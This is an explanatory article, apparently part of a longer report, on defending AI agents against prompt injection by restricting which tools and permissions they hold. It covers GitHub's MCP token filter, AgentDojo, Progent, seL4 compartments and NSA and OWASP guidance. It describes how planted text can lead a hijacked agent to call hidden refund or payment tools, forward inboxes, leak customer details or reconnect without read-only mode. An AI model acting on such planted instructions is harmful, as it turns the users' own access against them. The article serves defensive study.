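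Whoever sets up the client chooses the tool groups and whether to use read-only mode. GitHub's hosted server reads these settings from the web address or a request header, so anyone who holds the same login token can connect again without the read-only setting. A hijacked coding agent could do this if it can run shell commands and read the token from a file. Groups and read-only mode limit which tools a model is offered, but the token's permissions determine what its holder can do.

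In January 2026 GitHub added a filter based on those permissions. As GitHub (2026) explains, the result depends on how the user logs in:

- With a classic personal access token, the server hides the tools that the token's permissions don't cover.
- With a fine-grained token, a newer kind, the server shows every tool, and GitHub's API refuses the calls that the token doesn't allow.
- With OAuth on the hosted server, the server asks for further permission when a tool needs it.

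Suppose a developer creates a classic token that covers repositories but not gists (short pieces of text or code shared on GitHub), and switches on the gist tool group, which is off by default. When the server starts, it recognises the classic token by its first characters, gets the token's permissions from GitHub's API, and hides the tools that need permissions the token lacks. *GitHub Copilot Personal Access Token Permissions for MCP*, a software vendor's blog post, describes the same case and lists `create_gist` and `update_gist` among the hidden tools. The agent's list still has `get_file_contents` and `issue_write`. If the developer also turns on read-only mode, `issue_write` disappears too, and the agent can read code and issues but can't change them through this server.

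This filter keeps almost nothing secret, because the server's code is public and anyone can look up the gist tools. GitHub says the filter is meant to reduce clutter and errors from attempts at operations that the token can't perform. According to Glama's *PAT Scope Filtering*, another copy of GitHub's documentation, a user may see all the tools if the server fails to detect the token's permissions. That fits GitHub's stated reasons, since a filter meant for security would normally show no tools in that case. The server also needs a restart before it detects a change in the permissions.

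The length of a token's tool list is a poor guide to how safe the token is. A fine-grained token gets a longer list than a classic token but can do less damage, because its owner can restrict it to chosen repositories, while a classic token works on every repository the owner can reach. A better guide is GitHub's (2025) advice to give tokens the least privilege they need.

### Why the server has to refuse hidden tools

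A filter changes only the answer to a list request. If the tent company's server leaves `issue_refund` out of the customers' list but never checks who calls the tool, honest customers' assistants won't know it exists, but a customer who learns its name and arguments elsewhere can still use it.

A hijacked agent is in much the same position as that customer. `issue_refund` may never have been in the model's list, but the attacker's text can supply the name and the arguments. If neither the application nor the server checks the call, the server will run it.

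Callers can't use GitHub's hidden tools without permission, because each user supplies a token and GitHub's API checks it on every operation. This doesn't work if the MCP server uses one stored password for everybody, as the exposed servers in Wiz's survey did. Only the MCP server can then check the caller's permissions, and if it doesn't, filtering the list won't stop callers from using the hidden tools.

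### AgentDojo's tool filter

Before GitHub introduced its filter, Debenedetti and colleagues tested a simple way of limiting tools to the task on GPT-4o in their 2024 AgentDojo experiments on prompt injection. Before the agent read any outside text, the model received the user's request and the names of the available tools and listed the ones it would need, and the program removed the rest. An agent summarising emails would keep the tool for reading them and lose the tool for sending them, so text hidden in an email could not make it forward the inbox.

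With the filter, the attack success rate fell to 7.5%. The starting rate is unclear because the paper's tables give both 47.7% and 57.7% for what appears to be the same attack on the same undefended model. Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, recomputed the rates from the published logs for 76 of the 97 tasks and found a fall from 45.7% to 6.5%, which supports the reported 7.5% and the lower starting rate of 47.7%. The filter did not reduce the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, as the agent finished 69.7% with the filter and 67.1% without it.

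The filter worked well partly because of how the benchmark pairs tasks with attacks. Many user tasks only require reading something, while the attacker usually wants to send or change something. But in 17% of the test cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough for the attack. If attacks succeed in those cases about as often as elsewhere, roughly 48% of the time, they alone would produce an overall success rate of about 8%. The rate that remained was 7.5%, so the filter probably stopped nearly all the attacks that needed another tool and few of those that didn't.

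Debenedetti and colleagues describe two more weaknesses. The model can't choose tools in advance if it has to read something to learn what the task involves. And if a user gives the agent several tasks in one long conversation, an attacker could plant text instructing the agent to wait until a later task gives it the tools the attack needs.

### Tests of task-scoped permissions in 2025 and 2026

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) addresses the difficulty of choosing an agent's tools in advance. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email, and the agent can learn that the job involves posting to Slack only by reading the email. A language model writes initial rules from the user's request, covering both tool names and arguments, and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A separate program then uses formal logic to check whether each change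 would allow anything new. A person or a preset policy decides whether to accept any change that would, and all other changes take effect immediately.

On AgentDojo, this reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%, and only 6% of the updates required approval. Shi, He and colleagues report that the agent stayed as useful as before. The logic check detects when a change adds permissions but not whether the user or an attacker made it, so the protection still depends on the approver.

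*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) moves the limit out of the agent's own software. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls what other programs can reach. Many of its security properties are proved, but the proofs don't cover the test build used in the experiment. The agent ran in a compartment that could reach only the functions its task needed, although the model's tool list still included every function.

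The researchers ran 249 of AgentDojo's attack cases three times each with GPT-4o mini. Attacks succeeded in 48% of runs when the compartment could reach every function and in 7% when it could reach only the necessary ones. Under attack, the model attempted 2,095 calls to functions outside its permissions, and the kernel blocked every one. Without an attack, the agent completed 58% of tasks, down from 68%, but with only 37 tasks, this difference could be due to chance.

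Some of the failures came from the model choosing a function that it could see but not use. Blocking the calls provides the security, but these failures are a good reason to shorten the list too, so that the model doesn't waste attempts. AgentDojo's filter, which removed the tools from view, caused no such loss, though it ran on a different model.

In a second test, a script replaced the model and made every call the attack required, as an attacker with full control of the agent would. It succeeded in 248 of the 249 cases with every function available, and in 67 (27%) with the limited set. The 27% figure doesn't depend on how easily planted text can manipulate a particular model, so it should stay valid longer than the other results. In the main test, many of the attacks that succeeded despite the limit used a payment function, which the agent legitimately had for paying a bill, to send money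 to the attacker.

Even these figures are a best case, because the researchers took each task's permissions from the benchmark's own solution. Shavit had a model write the list of allowed tools from the user's request, as a real product would have to. The lists averaged about four tools out of a catalogue of 11 to 28. They cut attack success from 45.7% to about 10% but blocked 16.2% of harmless tasks, nearly always because the model had left out a tool the task needed.

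Shavit got a better result by adding limits on arguments and letting the agent freely look up the user's own data, reasoning that a lookup does no harm until the agent sends or changes something. This version let 4.3% of attacks through and blocked 8.8% of harmless tasks, but it marked about another 17% as suspicious, which someone would have to review. Rules about the order of calls lowered attack success further but blocked many more harmless tasks. All these figures come from checking recorded calls, not from running agents. A live agent might find a way around a block, so more attacks would succeed than reported, or it might finish a harmless task by another route, so fewer harmless tasks would fail.

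Permissions can also be part of the login. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) recorded each request a hijacked model made and submitted it twice, once with a broad login and once with a narrow login that covered only the actions and resources of the task. The five small models tested made 2,054 requests outside their task after reading the attacker's text. With the broad login, 1,649 of these ran, and the rate of harmful calls was between 8.9% and 37.8% depending on the model. With the narrow login, none ran, and two other versions of it gave the same result. The narrow login did not change how often the models were hijacked, because both logins were tested on the same requests.

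The researcher wrote the permissions for each of the 128 scenarios by hand, so the zero shows that the check works, but a company might not write its own permissions correctly. The main experiment didn't measure whether the agent finished its task, but a small extension on AgentDojo did. Without an attack, the agent completed 9 of 24 runs with either login, which is too few runs to reveal a modest drop in task completion.

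| Test | Who set the limits | Attack success | Cost in harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, *Progent* | A model, with approval for additions | 39.9% to 1.0% | None reported |
| *Taming AI Agents with seL4* | The benchmark's solutions | 48% to 7% | Completed tasks fell from 68% to 58% |
| Shavit, tool list only | A model | 45.7% to about 10% | 16.2% blocked |
| Shavit, with argument limits and free lookups | A model | 45.7% to 4.3% | 8.8% blocked, about 17% more sent for review |
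| Hagverdiyev, main experiment | The researcher | 8.9%–37.8% to zero, by model | Not measured |

Most of these tests used old or small models, and newer ones resist the same attack without help. When Shavit tested GPT-5.2 without any defence, it followed none of 20 injections. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which puts a gateway between the agent and its tools, likewise found that no attacks succeeded against two 2026 models even without the gateway's help. With a strict list of permitted actions, the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 100% to 80%, because the gateway blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. On this test, the limits would have blocked legitimate work without preventing any attacks.

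That conclusion is too harsh for real use. The attack text in AgentDojo has been public since 2024, and an attacker can write something new. The models in the *aiAuthZ* test also made seven calls that served the attacker. The gateway stopped those calls, though no attack would have reached its goal even without it. For current models, task-scoped permissions are best seen as a safeguard against an attack that the model doesn't resist, with the drawback that they block some legitimate tasks.

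### When a stranger sets the task

These defences guard against text that the agent reads later, but they assume the user's request is trustworthy. That assumption fails for the tent company's support agent, because its tasks arrive as emails from strangers. If a model chooses the tools by reading the email, an attacker who asks for a refund gets an agent with `issue_refund`.

The company could instead let ordinary software choose which agent handles each email. Emails about deliveries would go to an agent that never has the refund tool, and refund requests would go to one that can't pay without an employee's approval. An attacker could still pick the category, but each category would have a fixed limit on what its agent can do.

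Even then, the delivery agent needs `find_order` and `send_email`, which are enough to send one customer's details to another. Removing tools can't solve this problem, which is the same one as in AgentDojo's 17%. The server would have to restrict the arguments, so that `find_order` returns only the orders of the person who wrote the email and `send_email` can reply only to that person. The company would also need to verify the sender's address, since people can forge it. With these checks, a stranger who had read the full tool list could do little with it through this agent.

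### Loading descriptions on demand

Anthropic's tool search has a different purpose, which is to save tokens and help Claude pick tools accurately. Tokens here are the word fragments used to measure text for a model, not login tokens. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of five servers with 58 tools, whose definitions take up about 55,000 tokens before the user types anything. According to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, Claude gets noticeably worse at choosing the right tool once it has more than 30 to 50.

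With tool search, the developer still supplies every definition but marks most of them to be loaded later. The model starts with the search tool and perhaps three to five tools that it uses often. When a task requires another tool, the model searches the names, descriptions and arguments of the rest, and the system loads the full definitions of the three to five best matches for the model to choose from.

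In Anthropic's example with more than 50 tools, tool search reduced the text in the model's context from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. Anthropic says the typical saving is 85%. In its internal tests with large tool libraries, accuracy rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. The stronger model gained less, and both are now old, so accuracy may improve less for current models. The saving in tokens doesn't depend on the model in the same way. Tool search is now on by default for most models in Anthropic's kit for building agents.

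None of this restricts access. A hijacked agent can search for a payment tool as easily as an uncompromised one, and the attacker can include instructions on what to look for. A stranger who asks the agent about its tools may at first get a shorter answer, but can ask it to search for more. Anyone who can query the MCP servers directly still gets their full lists.

Tool search may even make the agent's abilities easier to discover. Anthropic advises developers to write clear, specific names and descriptions so that searches find the right tool, and to summarise in the system prompt what kinds of tools are available. This helps the agent, but it also gives a stranger who extracts the prompt a summary of which systems the agent can reach.

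The one security benefit of deferred loading is probably that it exposes fewer conversations to poisoned descriptions. A malicious description enters the model's context only when a search returns it, instead of when the client connects. An attacker can still write a description that matches many searches, much as ToolHijacker's descriptions did, so it doesn't prevent the attack. Anthropic doesn't claim deferred loading as a defence.

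GitHub also saved space by merging tools. It replaced the separate tools for its project-planning feature with three broader ones, which cut the space they used by about 23,000 tokens, or half. But merging tools can make permissions coarser. The new `projects_write` tool creates, updates and manages project items, so a rule based only on tool names can no longer let an agent update an item without also letting it create one. Read-only mode can still leave the tool out.

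### Official guidance

In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026), the US National Security Agency (NSA) recommends caution with automatic tool discovery unless something checks where the tools come from or who is authorized to use them. It also suggests grouping tools by the sensitivity of their data, so that a weather tool and a health-records tool don't share the same access. If an MCP server doesn't need certain files or internal networks, the operator should block its access to them while it runs, not just leave them out of its instructions.

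The NSA's guidance focuses on what agents and tools can do, and gives no separate advice on filtering tool lists. It criticises MCP for having no way to exchange role-based permissions when a client and server connect. It also tells organisations to scan their own networks for MCP servers that answer without a login, which would show them what an intruder could find. The guidance refers to the November 2025 version of the protocol, so it doesn't cover the July 2026 changes.

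The NSA uses GitHub's server as a bad example, objecting that users grant the tools blanket access to act for them across public and private repositories, which let malicious or compromised tools copy private material into public view. The permission filter that GitHub had introduced four months earlier doesn't fix this, because a classic token with access to repositories keeps both the reading and writing tools for all of them. A fine-grained token limited to one repository would prevent most of the damage, and read-only mode would remove the tools for publishing what the agent had read. The NSA's description is therefore fair for a user who grants a broad login, but GitHub also offers narrower ones and tells users to enable whatever permissions they feel comfortable granting their AI tools.

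OWASP's list of ten MCP risks includes permissions that grow over time. Its entry on this risk, *MCP02:2025*, recommends deciding each agent's minimum permissions before it goes into use, giving every agent its own identity, and making permissions expire. Its example of a suitably narrow permission is write access to certain branches of a repository rather than the whole repository. It also recommends software that blocks forbidden tool calls while the agent is running, which a filtered tool list does not do.

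In one of OWASP's scenarios, a developer lets an agent write to a repository for a temporary test and never withdraws the permission. Later, a malicious contributor proposes a change, the agent merges it automatically, and the company's systems install the attacker's code. An expiry date would have removed the permission when the test ended. On GitHub's server, a classic token with extra permissions gets a longer tool list after the next restart. A company that saved and compared its agents' lists could therefore notice some forgotten permissions before an attacker did.
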